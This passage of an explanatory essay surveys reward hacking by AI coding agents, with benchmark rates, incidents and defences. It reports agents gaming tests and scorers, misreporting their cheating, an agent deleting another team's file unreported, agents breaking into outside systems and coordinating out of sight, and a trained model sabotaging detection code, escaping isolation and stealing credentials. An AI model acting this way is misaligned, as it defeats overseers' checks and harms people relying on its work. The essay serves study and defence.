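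*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The formula for RL also fitted these methods when GPT-4's preferences were used to measure quality.

But quality doesn't have to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work that found conditions under which quality improves steadily, declines immediately, or declines and then improves. According to the paper, a score that is always too high by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks every program correctly. Errors matter if they favour the kind of program that optimisation produces.

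Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of human judgment can support. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that the trainer allows, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, moving further from the starting model brings no more improvement and may do harm. Because of the logarithm, improving a model through judgment takes a rapidly growing number of comparisons. Leaving constants aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by 41 per cent, and doubling the gain available from 10,000 comparisons would take 10¹⁶. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained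 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

This limit matters most for usability and maintainability, where a trainer has little except comparisons to use. The proof assumes that the trainer picks the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about their quality. If judges keep comparing the model's newest and best programs, the limit may not apply in this form. It also doesn't apply directly to tests, timers and proof checkers, which aren't trained on comparisons.

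### Cases of cheating on code

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced a system in which language models wrote GPU kernels, short programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The company reported that many ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual versions. Outside programmers soon found that some of the kernels didn't do the computation they were meant to do, and that one with a reported speed-up of about 150 times was roughly three times slower than the usual version. Sakana corrected its claims and acknowledged that its system had exploited a weakness in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

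ImpossibleBench, also from 2025, measures how often models cheat in this way. It takes ordinary coding tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions has to fail, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version based on SWE-bench.

Such behaviour can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, based on the same attempts, was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

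METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had already argued that misunderstanding isn't the cause. When asked, the models disavowed this behaviour and showed that they knew users didn't want it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unapproved message board. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Anyone who designs a reward for agents this capable has to protect more than the test file.

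### How often current agents cheat

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic through 475 security-test attempts each, and all five cheated, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. It found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks training methods play a large part.

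A later comparison covers more companies. The AI safety firm Gray Swan put agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. Its measure covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries. When one agent had to free up space in a shared store, for example, it deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Faisal gives these results from December 2026:

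| Model | Scenarios with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the leaders mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but the gap between the top and the bottom is much too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan paid for the test, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

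CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has the same models at the bottom as Gray Swan's comparison but different ones at the top. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates of 78 per cent for Grok and 75 per cent for Gemini and DeepSeek. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11 per cent, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 per cent. Any OpenAI model in CheatBench must have cheated at least 39 per cent of the time, although OpenAI models took the first four places in Gray Swan's comparison. The two groups may have tested different versions. Still, a low cheating rate on one benchmark is poor evidence that a model will behave well when it could cheat in other ways.

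### What else a model learns by cheating

Cheating in training can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment on coding tasks from its own production training. The researchers picked tasks they knew a model could exploit, and gave a pretrained model documents or prompts describing such exploits so that it would find them. They then trained it with ordinary RL.

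The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the point where it was cheating on more than 2 per cent of its attempts, it also got worse on all six of the study's measures of misbehaviour, none of which the training had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12 per cent of the time. For comparison, they ran RL on the same tasks while discouraging the exploits. Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made the cheating model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

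One remedy tested, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to disregard instructions only when the cheating breaks them.

Inoculation is useful for safety but doesn't help with the fourth premise, since the model is still rewarded for programs that don't work. Preventing the exploits also stopped the wider misbehaviour and, unlike inoculation, could lead to better programs.

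The researchers made cheating more likely than usual by supplying the knowledge and choosing the tasks. Anthropic later trained a much larger model on many exploitable production tasks, to see what might happen if a developer made no serious effort to prevent cheating. In simulated security tests, that model escaped its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward.

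### How far the defences help

The simplest defence is to hide the tests. In ImpossibleBench, cheating fell almost to zero when models couldn't see them. But the rewards still depend on the hidden tests, so each one carries some information about what the tests accept. After thousands of updates, the model may have adapted to gaps in tests it has never read. A trainer therefore also needs a second set of checks that never affects the reward, to detect when the reward rises and the score on those checks doesn't. *Better Call Reward* made this kind of comparison by tracking the correlation between its two rewards during training, and found it close to zero.

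Hidden tests are also less useful for catching cheating than one might expect. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy, and compared several ways of detecting it. A language model that judged the solutions was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and hidden tests added only a little.

A separate verifier keeps the scoring outside the agent's control. In *Accelerate Bench*, for example, agents never saw the checking code. Liu and colleagues tested their verifier on 14 programs they had prepared for two of the tasks. It accepted all six valid programs and rejected all eight invalid ones. Four of the invalid programs had passed tests of the component they changed and failed only when the verifier ran the whole application. However, eight is a small sample, and it included only faults the researchers had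 thought of.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured the effect of such protection on 13 models, using tasks with natural-looking shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Hardening the environment cut exploits by 87.7 per cent without making the agents' work less correct. This is a large improvement for a product, but it may not be enough for training. If exploits fall from 10 per cent of attempts to 1.2 per cent, and the model solves a hard task without an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, about 92 per cent of the rewarded attempts are still exploits.

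Correctness gates and isolated timing deal with the narrower problems that came up in training for speed. Isolated timing reduces errors like one that Chambon and colleagues cite from an earlier project, in which a program appeared to run 1.91 times as fast as identical code. But neither would have been enough in the Sakana case, where the weakness was in the correctness gate itself.

Auditors can look for cheating after the fact or for weak points beforehand. The US standards agency NIST found cheating by reading records of what agents did on 40 security tasks. It found three cases of GPT-5 solving a task with answers from the internet, one of o3 doing so, and none for the other models. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for weak points. It sorts past incidents into eight recurring kinds of flaw and introduces BenchJack, which has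 coding agents inspect a benchmark for these flaws before anyone relies on it. A trainer could do the same with training tasks, which are too numerous for people to inspect.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a weak audit. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning didn't solve this either, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some models wrote hardly any reasoning for the step where they cheated, and others reasoned about whether an action was cheating and then did it anyway.

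Using several signals helps if they fail in different ways. Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of exploits. If their misses are independent, only 1 per cent get past both. If both checks are language models with the same blind spots, 10 per cent may still get past both. Differences in what the signals miss probably explain why adding a scanner or a learned scorer to real attacks helped in the security experiments. Aouad and colleagues also note that combining several reward models can reduce overoptimisation.

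### Whether checks can keep up with models

Some encouraging results support the view that checks will keep pace. AISI found no tendency for stronger models to cheat more. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5.5 hacked its reward in 4.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 14.1 per cent for its weaker predecessor, Opus 5. OpenAI says in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or get around controls, though that is a company's account of its own product. Better models also make better auditors, so progress in writing programs brings progress in checking them.

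The opposite view is that the gap will widen once no human can read the programs. Auditing already seems to get harder as programs grow. In ImpossibleBench, language models asked to spot the cheating caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on short contest problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on changes to real projects. AISI warns that more capable models could cheat in ways nobody foresaw, or hide their cheating more carefully.

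A falling rate of detected cheating could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitors if that is the most efficient way to get the reward. Exploits that a monitor misses still earn the reward, even if the trainer penalises every one it catches.

The trainer can estimate what the monitors miss by planting known exploits and counting how many the monitor finds. Another way is to have two auditors search separately. If one finds 40 exploits, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the total is probably around 60 (40 × 30 / 20), of which about 10 are still undetected. This assumes that the auditors' misses are independent. The estimate will be too low if both overlook the same well-hidden exploits, which is likely if they are copies of the same model.

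How much a program's readability matters depends on what the program is for. A script can check the factors of a large number without anyone understanding how the program found them. Rerunning a GPU kernel on another machine is enough to show that it is slower than its maker claimed. For this kind of work, the first view has the better evidence, if the scoring runs somewhere the model can't reach and somebody keeps testing whether the model can reach it.

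The second view is more convincing for qualities that depend on judgment. Maintainers could reject so many of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified because they could read the code. If programs become too complicated for people to read, trainers will have to rely on slow evidence from real use or on another model's evaluation, which may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the program.
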